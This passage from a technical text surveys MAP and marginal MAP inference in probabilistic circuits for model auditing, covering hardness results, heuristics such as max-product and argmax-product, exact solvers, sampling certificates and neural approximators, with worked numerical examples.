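Peharz and colleagues tested how often the approximation fails on circuits with random weights over 4, 9 and 16 binary variables, finding the true optimum by listing every state. For each size, they built 100 circuits under each of three settings for the random weights. With 4 variables, max-product found the optimum in 52 to 72 of the 100 circuits, depending on the setting. With 9 variables it found the optimum in 6 to 32, and with 16 in 1 to 5. At 16 variables, the state it returned was typically about half as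 probable as the best one. Random weights may be harder than learned ones, but these circuits were also much smaller than those used in practice.

### A maximum that encodes an independent set

The query itself is NP-hard, so the failure is not limited to max-product. Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017) prove this in *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* by a reduction from the maximum independent set problem. That problem, which is also NP-hard, is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

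For each vertex i, the reduction creates a binary variable Xi, which is 1 if i is in the set, and one mixture component. Component i always sets Xi to 1 and the variables of i's neighbours to 0, and it sets every other variable by a fair coin flip. If i has nᵢ neighbours in a graph of n vertices, there are n − nᵢ − 1 coin flips, and the component's weight is proportional to 2^(n−nᵢ−1) to cancel the factor of 1/2 from each flip.

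For example, the path 1–2–3 joins vertex 2 to both of the others. Components 1 and 3 each have one coin flip and component 2 has none, so the weights are in the ratio 2:1:2, or 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Four states have nonzero probability.

| State (X1, X2, X3) | From component 1 | From component 2 | From component 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
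| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| (1,0,1) | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The most probable state is (1,0,1), with probability 2/5, and it encodes the independent set {1, 3} of size 2. Each chosen vertex without a chosen neighbour adds the same amount to a state's probability, here 1/5, so dividing the highest probability by that amount gives the size of the largest independent set. A fast exact method for finding the most probable state would therefore also give a fast way to find that size for any graph.

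Max-product also fails on these circuits. Each component's best score is 1/5, so the three components tie, and nothing in the scores favors the overlap between components 1 and 3.

### How large the error can be

An auditor might accept a state whose probability is provably close to the maximum. Conaty and colleagues show that the best approximation a fast algorithm can guarantee depends on the circuit's height, the largest number of edges between the root and an input node.

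The query is easy for a circuit of height 1. Such a circuit is either a mixture over one variable, whose values a program can list, or a product of independent variables, whose most probable values the program can find separately.

A circuit of height 2 with a sum node at its root is a mixture of such products, like the three-component circuit. With k components, max-product returns a state at least 1/k as probable as the best one, because the best state's probability is the sum of k contributions, none of which exceeds the best score that max-product found. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a state within a factor of k^0.99 of the best on every circuit, or within k to any other fixed power below 1, because it could then be used to approximate the maximum independent set more closely than is possible. The result also covers an average of several deterministic circuits, so an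 auditor who combines deterministic models into an ensemble can lose the fast query that each one allowed.

For circuits of height 3 or more, the unavoidable error can be exponential. The proof starts from a height-2 circuit like the one in the hardness proof for high powers. The circuit's value for a state is proportional to the number of clauses in a 3-SAT formula that the state satisfies. If the formula has ten clauses, the maximum value is at least 10/9 times as high when the formula is satisfiable as when it is not, and a rough approximation could miss this gap.

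Multiplying q copies of the circuit under a new product node, with separate variables for each copy, widens the gap to (10/9)^q. This is because the copies are independent, so the maximum of the product is the product of the maxima. With 100 copies the gap is about 37,600, although the circuit is only about 100 times larger. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 10,000 of the optimum could then decide whether the formula is satisfiable. By choosing q suitably, Conaty and colleagues rule out any guarantee of the form 2^(s^ε), where s is the size of the input and ε is below 1, unless P = NP.

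On circuits of any height, max-product's error factor is guaranteed to be at most the product of the numbers of children of all the sum nodes. With twenty sum nodes of two children each, this bound allows the returned state to be a million times less probable than the best one. Mei and colleagues reached a similar negative result through Bayesian networks and concluded that a useful general bound is almost certainly unattainable. Any assurance about an answer's quality has to come from computation on the particular circuit.

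### Argmax-product

Conaty and colleagues also propose a simple improvement, argmax-product, which works upwards and passes along states as well as scores. At each sum node, it takes the best state found for each child, evaluates that state under the whole weighted sum, and keeps the one with the highest value. On the three-component circuit, the candidates are (0,0) and (1,1), with full values of 0.40 and 0.54, so argmax-product correctly returns (1,1). The extra evaluations raise the running time from linear to quadratic in the worst case.

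The method still fails when the best state is not the most probable state of any child. In the circuit for the path 1–2–3, suppose each coin lands on 0 with probability 0.51. The three candidates are then (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), none of which has a probability above 0.204. The method misses (1,0,1), which has probability 0.392.

Argmax-product can return a less probable state than max-product when sum nodes are nested, although Conaty and colleagues state that it never does. Their claim holds for circuits of height 2, where both methods choose among the same candidates if they break ties alike. One counterexample mixes the three-component circuit, with weight 0.6, and a fourth component D, with weight 0.4. In D, X1 is always 0 and X2 is 0 with probability 0.49. Max-product returns (0,0), whose probability is 0.6·0.40 + 0.4·0.49 = 0.436. Argmax-product discards (0,0) inside the three-component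 circuit, before counting D's contribution, and returns (1,1), whose probability is 0.6·0.54 = 0.324. An auditor can avoid the problem by running both methods and keeping the more probable state.

In experiments by Conaty and colleagues, argmax-product usually found more probable states than max-product. On circuits encoding random graphs of 5 to 80 vertices, its states were on average 1.04 to 3.96 times as probable, depending on the graph's size and density. On ten circuits learned from datasets in the public UCI repository, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.62 without evidence and from 1.00 to 1.37 with half the variables observed.

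These ratios compare two heuristics, so a ratio near 1 does not show that either is near the optimum. Katague (2020), in *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Reformulation Approach to Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, tested both on encoded random graphs of 10 to 20 vertices whose optimum was known. The two heuristics found equally probable states on every graph, but these states had only 14% to 25% of the optimal probability. This is probably because the program broke ties between coin values in favour of 0, which leaves a single vertex in each candidate set. The percentages fit this explanation, since they equal one divided by the size of the largest independent set.

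### Exact search

The exact solver of Mei and colleagues fixes variables one at a time and uses marginals, which the circuit computes quickly, to discard groups of states. No state can be more probable than the group it belongs to, so if the states with X1=0 have a lower total probability than the best state found so far, the solver can skip them all.

Suppose the search starts on the three-component circuit with max-product's answer, (0,0), which has probability 0.40. The states with X1=1 have a total probability of 0.57, so it explores them first. It discards (1,0), at 0.03, and finds (1,1), at 0.54. The states with X1=0 total only 0.43, so none of them can beat (1,1), and the search has proved that (1,1) is optimal.

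Three refinements make this practical. Two passes give all the single-variable marginals, so the solver can remove many values at once. It branches on the variable with the fewest values left and tries that variable's most probable value first. Every few levels, it folds the fixed variables into the weights, which shrinks the circuit.

Mei and colleagues tested the solver on circuits learned from twenty datasets, with 1,000 problems per dataset and a limit of ten minutes per problem. In the main test they maximised over 30% of the variables, observed another 30% and summed out the rest. Summing out produces a smaller circuit, on which the task is again to find the most probable complete state. The full solver finished every problem on six datasets and none on eight. The number of variables is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the solver finished 980 problems on a dataset with 1,556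 variables but only 201 on one with 100.

The true optimum is known for the six datasets where the solver always finished. On these, max-product found it in 60% to 94% of problems, and argmax-product in at least 95%. Mei and colleagues also introduced a method that keeps the 100 most valuable parse trees, evaluates each tree's state in full and returns the best state. It found the optimum in at least 98% of problems. The heuristics did much better here than on random weights or encoded graphs, but exact search was easiest on these circuits, and the heuristics may do worse on the others.

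### Integer programs

*Two Reformulation Approaches to Maximum-A-Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Reis and colleagues, 2020) translates the query into either a maximization problem on a Bayesian network or a mixed-integer linear program, both of which have mature solvers. A mixed-integer linear program maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

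Katague explains the second translation in detail. A circuit multiplies quantities together, which a linear program cannot do directly. The translation processes the variables in an order that ensures each product contains one continuous quantity μ, between 0 and 1, and one binary variable x. It can then replace μ·x with a new variable z and require

0 ≤ z ≤ x and μ + x − 1 ≤ z ≤ μ.

If x is 0, the first condition forces z to be 0. If x is 1, the second forces z to equal μ.

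On encoded graphs of 20 vertices, building and solving the program took 4.4 seconds, while a version of Mei and colleagues' search with only the basic discarding rule took 749 seconds. Both found the optimum. A solver stopped early also gives the auditor a circuit-specific bound on how far its current answer could be from the optimum.

The weakness is numerical precision. The solver in these tests tolerates errors of about 10⁻⁶, and Katague began to find wrong answers on graphs of more than 50 vertices, where the highest probability was below that tolerance. Large circuits can easily reach this range, since with only 20 uniformly distributed binary variables, every state has a probability just below 10⁻⁶.

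### Sampling with a certificate

Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, accept a small, stated chance of error instead. Their method draws random states from the circuit given the evidence, computes the exact probability of each and keeps the most probable one. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned state is at least 1 − ε times as probable as the most probable state.

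The method stops once the number of samples reaches (1 − ε)·ln(1/δ)/p̂, where p̂ is the probability of the best state so far. Let p* be the probability of the true optimum. If the method returns a state with p̂ below (1 − ε)p*, it has drawn more than ln(1/δ)/p* samples without finding the optimum, which happens with probability at most δ.

The method can also stop early by adding up the probabilities of the distinct states it has seen. In the three-component circuit, it can stop after a single draw of (1,1), which has probability 0.54, because the other states total only 0.46 and so none can be more probable. If it has drawn only (0,0), which has probability 0.40, it has to continue because the remaining 0.60 could include a more probable state.

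The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p*, so the method is fast only when the most probable state is not too rare. In theory, this means that 1/p* grows at most polynomially with the number of variables. Shorvon and colleagues prove that no method based purely on independent samples can reliably certify an answer sooner. With ε and δ both at 1% and their limit of 2.5 million samples, the sampling rule can certify only states with a probability above about 1.8 in a million.

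A second version also examines the neighbours of promising states, such as those that differ in one variable. If states near the optimum have similar probabilities, certification needs fewer samples, but the auditor has to justify that assumption. A third version takes a fixed number of samples and reports which combinations of ε and δ they support. On one dataset that missed the 1% target, it still guaranteed a tolerance of 1% with a failure probability of 1.1%. On a harder dataset, the guarantee was a tolerance of 25% with a failure probability of 34%, which is too weak for most audits.

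Shorvon and colleagues compared their methods with five approximate ones on twenty datasets, ranking each method by the probability of the states it found. When 20% of the variables were unknown and the rest observed, sampling with neighbour checks ranked best or joint best on 16 datasets, argmax-product on 15 and max-product on 7. With 50% unknown, argmax-product did so on 18 and sampling with neighbour checks on 10. The comparison did not include exact solvers, so the rankings do not indicate how close any method came to the optimum.

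Starting the sampler from argmax-product's answer led to a more probable state in 40% of trials. In the other trials, the sampler could still provide a certificate for that answer, although a weaker one when it ran out of samples.

### Budgets and nearest states

Audit questions often add a condition to the maximization, and determinism alone may not be enough to keep it tractable. Suppose three warning flags are independent, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, and cost 5, 3 and 3 to investigate. The most probable state has all three flags raised, with probability 0.315, but investigating them costs 11. With a budget of 6, the best choice is the second and third flags, with probability 0.25·0.7·0.6 = 0.105. Starting with the most probable flag leaves too little budget for either of the others and gives only 0.75·0.3·0.4 = 0.09.

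This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and each flag's value is its log-odds. Any knapsack problem can be encoded with suitable probabilities, so the budgeted query is NP-hard even for independent variables, whose circuit is a single product node and trivially deterministic.

The problem is hard only when the costs have many digits. If the costs are whole numbers and the budget B is small, it can still be solved quickly on a deterministic, smooth and decomposable circuit. Each node stores a table of its highest value for each total cost from 0 to B. A product node combines its children's tables, and a sum node takes the largest weighted entry among its children for each cost. The running time is proportional to the circuit's size times B².

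The same method works for some nearest-state queries, such as finding the fewest changes to an applicant's record that would raise its probability to at least 1%. This query is tractable on such a circuit because each change adds only 1 to the distance, which keeps the distances small. Without determinism, the query is NP-hard, because even deciding whether any state reaches a given probability is NP-hard.

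Other conditions are hard even with determinism. An auditor might look for the nearest applicant about whom the model is uncertain, meaning its predicted probability of repayment is neither 0 nor 1. We can build a hard case from the circuits β and γ in the previous section, which are both nonzero exactly when a 3-SAT formula is satisfied. We divide each by its total, then join them under a root that uses β for applicants who repay and γ for those who default. This circuit is smooth, decomposable and deterministic, because its two halves require different outcomes. The model is uncertain about an applicant only if both β and γ are nonzero, so finding any such applicant would also give an assignment that satisfies the formula.

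If the auditor can write the condition as a deterministic circuit that returns 1 or 0 and is compatible with a deterministic model, the conditional maximum becomes tractable again. Multiplying the two circuits removes the states that violate the condition and preserves determinism, so max-product is exact on the result. For conditions without such a circuit, the auditor can add linear constraints, such as budgets or limits on the number of changed variables, to the integer program of Mauá and colleagues. The solver may then take exponential time.

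## Finding the most probable values of some variables while the rest are summed out

Often an auditor wants the most probable values of only some of the variables. In a model of machine failures, the question might be which combination of recorded faults is likeliest, whatever the hidden causes. In the lender's records, it might be the most common combination of age band, income band and district among applicants who defaulted, regardless of what else is on file. This is the marginal MAP query. It divides the variables into a query set Q, observed evidence E and a hidden set H, and asks for

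argmax_q Σ_h p(q, h, e).

The most probable values of some variables, with the rest summed out, can differ greatly from the values those variables take in the most probable complete state. Suppose 30% of defaulters share one profile, but their full records are spread evenly over 1,000 variants, so each variant has a probability of 0.03%. Suppose another profile occurs in only one variant, with a probability of 1%. The most probable complete record is that single variant, although its profile is thirty times rarer than the first.

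The terminology is confusing. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, lists half a dozen names for queries of this family and prefers "partial MAP" for this one. In his example, a doctor wants the most probable combination of two diseases given severe headaches, impaired memory and a clear brain scan, with the presence of a tumour and the level of serum calcium summed out. Shorvon and colleagues use "MAP" for both the complete and the marginal query, so an auditor has to check which query a claim of tractability covers.

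When the query set Q is small, a program can compute the marginal probability of every combination, using one pass for each. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, but forty have about a trillion, so the auditor needs another method.

### Why determinism is not enough

Determinism makes the most probable complete state easy to find, but it does not do the same for marginal MAP. The three-component circuit is a convenient illustration. Add a variable Z that names the component, so that the root becomes

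0.4·[Z=A]·A + 0.3·[Z=B]·B + 0.3·[Z=C]·C.

The root is now deterministic because a complete state includes a value of Z, and only one child can match it. Max-product correctly returns X1=0, X2=0, Z=A, which has probability 0.40. The probability of X1=1, X2=1 is split between Z=B and Z=C, with 0.27 in each.

An auditor who doesn't care about Z can sum it out, which recovers the original mixture. Its most probable state is (1,1), with probability 0.54. Finding the most probable complete state and then dropping Z incorrectly gives (0,0).

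We can attach such a label to any mixture, including the mixtures that encode independent sets. Marginal MAP is therefore NP-hard even on deterministic circuits, and the limits on approximation also carry over. The literature does not always distinguish the two queries. According to *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications* (2025), determinism makes it efficient to find the most probable state of a subset of the hidden variables. This is correct when the subset contains every unobserved variable, but not in general.

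### Which complexity class applies

Marginal MAP on Bayesian networks belongs to a harder class than any problem discussed so far. Kwisthout explains it through two satisfiability problems. The first, Majsat, is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Majsat is complete for the class PP, as is deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a given value. Sampling does not settle such questions reliably, because the margin may be a single assignment out of 2ⁿ.

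E-Majsat is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the first k variables makes a formula true for most settings of the others. For example, suppose we choose X1 in the formula (X1 or X2) and (X1 or X3). Setting X1 to 0 satisfies the formula for only one of the four settings of X2 and X3, but setting it to 1 satisfies the formula for all four, so the answer is yes. E-Majsat is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP machine could solve if it could get the answer to any PP problem in one step. Shorvon and colleagues note that marginal MAP on Bayesian networks is also NP^PP-complete. Even checking a proposed answer to marginal MAP is hard, because computing its probability requires a large sum.

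For any fixed setting of Q, a smooth and decomposable circuit can sum out the remaining variables in one pass. The decision version of marginal MAP is to determine whether some setting of Q has a probability above a given threshold. A proposed setting can be checked in linear time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete. An auditor may read elsewhere that marginal MAP is NP^PP-complete, but that classification does not apply to these circuits.

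| Model | Most probable complete state | Marginal MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Smooth, decomposable circuit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The same, and deterministic | linear time | NP-complete |
| The same, and Q-deterministic instead | NP-complete | linear time for that Q |

The entries for hard queries refer to their decision versions. On circuits, as in the tests by Mei and colleagues, summing out the variables H turns marginal MAP into a MAP query on the remaining circuit, so all the search, sampling and integer-programming methods for non-deterministic circuits then apply.

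The circuit can also compute the exact probability of any proposed setting of Q, regardless of its source. Showing that no other setting has a higher probability is much harder.

### Q-determinism and constrained vtrees

A circuit is Q-deterministic if fixing Q leaves at most one nonzero child at each sum node that involves Q. On such a circuit, one upward pass computes the answer. Sum nodes that involve Q take the largest weighted value among their children, and the other sum nodes add. The result is exact for the same reason that max-product is exact on a deterministic circuit.

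The labelled circuit above is Q-deterministic for Q = {Z}, where the pass returns A with probability 0.4, and for Q = {X1, Z}. It is not Q-deterministic for Q = {X1, X2}, because B and C are both nonzero at (1,1) once Z is summed out. So the same circuit can guarantee a linear-time answer for one choice of Q but not for another.

A circuit can be made Q-deterministic by building it on a constrained vtree. Starting from the root, this vtree splits off the variables of Q one at a time, until a single subtree holds all the others. If the circuit follows the vtree and branches on the value of each variable in Q as it comes up, every sum node that involves Q is Q-deterministic, and all the summing out happens below the last branch.

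This order can make the circuit exponentially larger. The circuit β from the proof about products has one factor Ei for each pair of copies, Xia and Xib, and returns 1 when every pair agrees. Suppose Q contains all the copies marked a. Fixing Xia leaves one nonzero child in Ei, so β is Q-deterministic, and its size is proportional to n. A constrained vtree would put all the a copies above all the b copies. The part of the circuit over the b copies would then need a separate node for each of the 2ⁿ settings of the a copies, which is more than a million for 20 pairs. A constrained vtree is therefore sufficient for a fast answer but not necessary.

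Both properties refer to a particular Q, so someone has to choose Q before building the circuit. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, consider this infeasible for anyone who wants to ask different questions of the same model. Auditors usually do, and they often receive the circuit from someone who did not know what they would ask.

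### Pruning a circuit for one query

Choi and colleagues instead start with any smooth and decomposable circuit and adapt it to one query at a time. Their solver keeps removing edges that cannot affect the answer until the answer is easy to read off.

The following circuit reproduces the numbers in their example. It has three variables, with Q = {X1, X2}. On each line, the hidden variable X3 originally selected one of the two main terms, and summing it out leaves both:

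- X1=1, weight 0.6: 0.7·(0.9·[X2=1] + 0.1·[X2=0]) + 0.3·[X2=0]
- X1=0, weight 0.4: 0.8·(0.8·[X2=1] + 0.2·[X2=0]) + 0.2·[X2=0]

The root is Q-deterministic because its children require different values of X1. The inner sums in brackets are also Q-deterministic. The sums that join the two main terms are not Q-deterministic, because both terms are nonzero when X2=0.

The solver first computes an upper bound at every node, taking the maximum at Q-deterministic sum nodes and adding at the other sum nodes, a method Huang, Chavira and Darwiche published in 2006. For X1=1, the bracket gives 0.9 and the whole line gives 0.7·0.9 + 0.3·1 = 0.93. No setting of X2 attains this, because the 0.9 comes from X2=1 and the 1 comes from X2=0. For X1=0, the bound is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·1 = 0.84. The root takes the larger of 0.6·0.93 = 0.558 and 0.4·0.84 = 0.336, so no setting of X1 and X2 has a probability above 0.558.

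The probability of any candidate is a lower bound on the maximum. Choi and colleagues use (0,1), whose probability is 0.4·0.8·0.8 = 0.256. Since the maximum is at most 0.558, the auditor already knows that this candidate is at least 0.256/0.558, or about 46%, as probable as the best one.

Next, the solver computes a bound for every edge. An edge bound limits the probability of any setting of Q whose computation uses that edge. It refers to the value at the root, not at the edge itself. The solver works downwards from the root's bound of 0.558. At a product node, or a sum node that is not Q-deterministic, every edge to a child inherits the node's bound. At a Q-deterministic sum node, using one edge means not using the others, so the bound can be lowered:

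edge bound = node's bound − t·(m − θm′).

Here m is the upper bound on the node's value, θ is the edge's weight, and m′ is the upper bound on the child's value. The bracketed term is the drop in the node's upper bound when the node is restricted to this child. The factor t is the product of the weights on the path from the root to the node, and it converts that drop into the corresponding drop at the root. If several paths lead to the node, the solver uses the largest inherited bound and the smallest t, which keeps the result valid.

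Consider the edge to 0.1·[X2=0] on the first line. The path to its bracket has weights 0.6 and 0.7, so t = 0.42, and the edge bound is

0.558 − 0.42·(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.222.

The candidate already has a probability of 0.256, so the best setting of Q cannot use this edge and the solver deletes it. The edge to 0.2·[X2=0] inside the bracket on the second line has a bound of 0.336 − 0.32·(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.144, so the solver deletes it too. It keeps the remaining edges, which have bounds of 0.336 or more.

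After these two deletions, the first line is 0.63·[X2=1] + 0.3·[X2=0], and the second is 0.64·[X2=1] + 0.2·[X2=0]. The terms within each line no longer overlap, so every sum node is Q-deterministic and one more upward pass gives the exact answer. The root takes the larger of 0.6·0.63 = 0.378 and 0.4·0.64 = 0.256. The most probable setting is therefore (1,1), with probability 0.378.

Pruning changes the distribution. For instance, the value of (1,0) falls from 0.222 to 0.18. The value of the best setting stays the same because computing it used none of the deleted edges. The pruned circuit is valid only for this query, so an auditor still needs the original for other questions.

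### Splitting when pruning stalls

Pruning alone may not be enough. In the three-component circuit with Z summed out, the root's upper bound is 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.94. If the candidate is (0,0), which has probability 0.40, no edge bound is low enough to delete anything.

The solver then splits the circuit on a variable in Q. It replaces the root with a sum node that has two children, one a copy of the circuit with the variable fixed at 0 and the other a copy with it fixed at 1. The distribution is unchanged, but the new root is deterministic with respect to that variable. Splitting the three-component circuit on X1 gives

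- X1=0: 0.40·[X2=0] + 0.03·[X2=1], with upper bound 0.43
- X1=1: 0.3·(0.9·[X2=1] + 0.1·[X2=0]) + 0.27·[X2=1], with upper bound 0.54.

The root's upper bound drops from 0.94 to 0.54. Both terms on the second line are largest at X2=1, so the solver evaluates (1,1), which has probability exactly 0.54. The upper and lower bounds are now equal, which proves (1,1) optimal after one split.

The solver alternates between pruning and splitting until the bounds meet. It needs at most |Q| splits, because by then the circuit branches on every variable in Q. Each split can double the circuit's size, so forty splits without pruning could multiply it by about a trillion. The method is therefore practical only if pruning deletes edges faster than splitting adds them. On one problem from the EachMovie data, Choi and colleagues show the circuit growing over the early rounds and then shrinking until it was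 smaller than at the start.

The choice of splitting variable matters a great deal. One rule picks the variable whose edges the solver has pruned most often, to limit the circuit's growth. Another rule worked better in the experiments. Under this rule, the solver computes the upper bounds that would result from fixing each variable at 0 and at 1. It gives priority to variables for which one of these bounds falls below the current candidate's probability, because it can then discard that half of the circuit.

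The method requires only smoothness and decomposability, so it can also find the most probable complete state of a non-deterministic circuit when H is empty.

### Results on learned circuits

Choi and colleagues tested the solver on circuits learned from twenty standard datasets with 16 to 1,556 variables. The circuits ranged in size from 3,177 to 745,815. For each dataset they generated ten random problems with 30% of the variables in Q, 30% observed and 40% hidden, and ten more with 50% in Q, 20% observed and 30% hidden. Each problem had a one-hour time limit. They compared the solver with the search-based solver of Mei and colleagues.

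| Problems solved, out of 200 | 30% in Q | 50% in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 124 | 105 |
| Pruning and splitting, by pruned edges | 155 | 146 |
| Pruning and splitting, by upper bounds | 199 | 187 |

Search was faster on the easiest datasets, taking a few thousandths or hundredths of a second, while the new solver took about half a second. The new solver was faster on harder datasets. On the Netflix data, with 30% of the variables in Q, it took 5.6 seconds on average, while search took 345. With 50% in Q, search solved none of the ten problems, while the new solver solved all ten in an average of 47 seconds each.

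The upper-bound rule solved every problem on 15 of the 20 datasets. The hardest dataset was a collection of BBC news articles, where it solved nine of ten problems with 30% of the variables in Q but only three of ten with 50%. As with search, the number of variables poorly predicted running time. With 50% in Q, the DNA data, which has 180 variables, took about 506 seconds per problem, while the Book data, which has 500, took 47 seconds.

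These are good results for an NP-hard query, so an auditor should try the exact solver before settling for an approximation. But the query sets were random, and each setting had only ten problems. An auditor's variables are likely to be related, which could make the problem easier or harder. The solver's edge bounds improve only at Q-deterministic nodes. A circuit made mostly of overlapping mixtures has few of these at the start, so pruning probably begins more slowly there.

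When the exact solver runs out of time, the sampling methods of Shorvon and colleagues are an alternative. A sample of complete states gives samples of Q directly, and the rest of the method is unchanged. With 20% of the variables in Q and 30% hidden, sampling with neighbour checks was best or tied for best on 19 of 20 datasets, argmax-product on 14 and max-product on one. With 50% in Q and 20% hidden, sampling with neighbour checks was best or tied on 11, argmax-product on 14 and max-product on none. On the larger datasets, the sampler often reached its limit before it could certify an answer at the intended level.

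### Neural approximators

An auditor who must answer the same kind of question for thousands of cases may not have seconds to spend on each. Arya, Rahman and Gogate (2024), in *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits*, train a neural network to propose an answer directly. The network takes the evidence as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each variable in Q, which they round to 0 or 1.

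Training on solved examples would require exact answers to many NP-hard problems. Arya and colleagues avoid this by using the circuit to score the network's output. They replace the input node [X=1] with the network's number for X, and [X=0] with one minus that number, then evaluate the circuit. Training adjusts the network to maximize this result, using gradients computed through the circuit in linear time. Sampling evidence from the circuit provides unlimited training cases.

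If the network outputs a for X1 and b for X2, the score of the three-component circuit is

0.40·(1−a)(1−b) + 0.03·(1−a)b + 0.03·a(1−b) + 0.54·ab.

This is the average probability of a state drawn at random by setting X1=1 with probability a and X2=1 with probability b. An average cannot exceed the largest value it includes, so the highest possible score is 0.54, at a = b = 1. In principle, then, the continuous problem has the same optimum as the original one.

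Gradient-based training may not reach it. The derivative of the score with respect to a is 0.88b − 0.37, which is negative when b is below about 0.42, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. If both outputs start below 0.42, following the gradient pushes them down to (0,0), where the score is 0.40. A penalty that Arya and colleagues add to favour outputs near 0 or 1 reduces rounding errors, but here it also pushes both outputs towards 0.

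They trained a separate network for each of 154 combinations of dataset and query size, on circuits with 46 to 22,027 nodes. On marginal MAP, the network's answers were more probable on average than max-product's in 97 combinations and less probable in 46. The network beat a method that sets each variable to its own most likely value in 102 combinations and lost in 34. That method can return an impossible answer. If a machine always has exactly one of three equally likely faults, each fault is more likely absent than present, so the method returns "no faults". The closest competitor fixes the variables one at a time, starting with the most certain, and updates the probabilities after each choice. The network beat it in 82 combinations and lost in 53.

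Speed is the main gain. A trained network took about 10 microseconds, compared with 7 milliseconds for max-product and roughly half a second for the one-at-a-time method. These times exclude training, and training a network for a single question makes little sense. Each network also works only for the division into query, evidence and hidden variables it was trained on, so Q is fixed in advance, as it is with Q-determinism.

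None of this certifies that an answer is optimal. The experiments compared the network with three fast heuristics but not with argmax-product or an exact solver, so they do not show how close its answers were to the best ones. The auditor can compute the exact probability of any proposed answer and then use that answer as the starting candidate for the pruning solver. Shorvon and colleagues' certificates also apply to candidates from any source, including a network.

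### Later networks, and learned bounds

Later work removed the fixed division of variables, but only for finding the most probable complete state. *A Neural Network Approach for Efficiently Answering Most Probable Explanation Queries* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2024) trains one network to handle any choice of evidence, on both circuits and graphical models. According to *SINE* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2025), that network still relied on further optimization for each query. *SINE* encodes the model's structure and parameters in the network's input and replaces simple rounding with two other methods, one of which keeps the values the network is confident about and passes the uncertain variables to a conventional solver. *SINE* addresses complete states in graphical models, not marginal MAP on circuits.

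In independent tests on complete states by Shorvon and colleagues, the any-evidence network ranked best on one of twenty datasets with 20% of the variables unknown and on none with 50% unknown. Plain max-product ranked ahead of it on almost all the datasets. The gains reported by a method's developers may therefore depend heavily on the circuits and baselines they chose.

Networks can also guide conventional solvers. In *Learning to Condition*, Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train a network to suggest which variables to fix first, based on how likely each value is to belong to an optimal solution and how much fixing it would simplify the problem. The solver can still prove optimality if it uses the suggestions only to decide where to search first, but if it fixes the suggested values permanently, a single mistake can exclude the best state.

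*Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a search that changes one variable at a time. It proves that if each step moves closer to the optimum with a probability α above 1/2, the expected number of steps is at most the initial distance divided by 2α − 1. For a search that starts 50 changes away with α = 0.6, this bound is 250 steps. However, an auditor cannot verify α without knowing the optimum, and the search cannot detect when it has reached it.

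*Learning to Bound* (Vyas, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee. It uses a network to predict an upper bound on the best completion of a partly assigned state, then raises the prediction by a margin estimated on separate test cases, so that each bound should be valid with a chosen probability. On 30 graphical models, the bounds were often much tighter than standard ones and took milliseconds to compute. But on one large grid model, only 17% of the bounds were valid at a target of 95%, though all the test bounds were valid at a target of 99.9%.

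Even a 99.9% target applies to each bound separately, so a search that evaluates 10,000 bounds could produce about ten invalid ones on average. One invalid bound is enough to make the search discard the best state. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a whole search. Learned bounds are also less necessary for circuits, because a single pass gives upper bounds that are always valid.

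None of these works reports a marginal MAP test on the largest circuits now trained on graphics processors, which have many millions of edges. The largest circuit in the pruning experiments had a size of 745,815, the largest used to test the neural approximators for marginal MAP had 22,027 nodes, and the three later papers on guiding and bounding search used graphical models instead of circuits. An auditor can still evaluate a candidate and compute an upper bound on a very large circuit, because a single pass remains feasible. It is not known whether pruning would keep such a circuit small enough for the search to bring the candidate's probability and the upper bound together.

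## Measuring uncertainty and comparing two circuits

An auditor may ask how uncertain a model is, or how much this year's version differs from last year's. The standard measures sum some function of the probabilities over every state, and that function often contains a logarithm. Determinism makes many of these sums easy to compute, and compatibility alone is enough for a few. Total variation and Wasserstein distance can be hard to compute even for circuits with both properties.

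### Entropy on a deterministic circuit

The entropy of a distribution is the average of log₂(1/p(x)) over states drawn from it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. A circuit can compute entropy in one pass if the logarithm can move down from the root to the input nodes. It can always pass a product node, because log(p₁p₂) = log p₁ + log p₂. Like a real power, it can also pass a deterministic sum node, where only one child, say child j, is nonzero at a possible state x:

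log(Σ_i θᵢpᵢ(x)) = log θⱼ + log pⱼ(x).

Averaging over x gives a rule for each kind of node. The entropy H of a product node is the sum of its children's entropies, and the entropy of a deterministic sum node is Σ_i θᵢ·(log₂(1/θᵢ) + H(pᵢ)). Computing the circuit's entropy with these rules takes time linear in its size.

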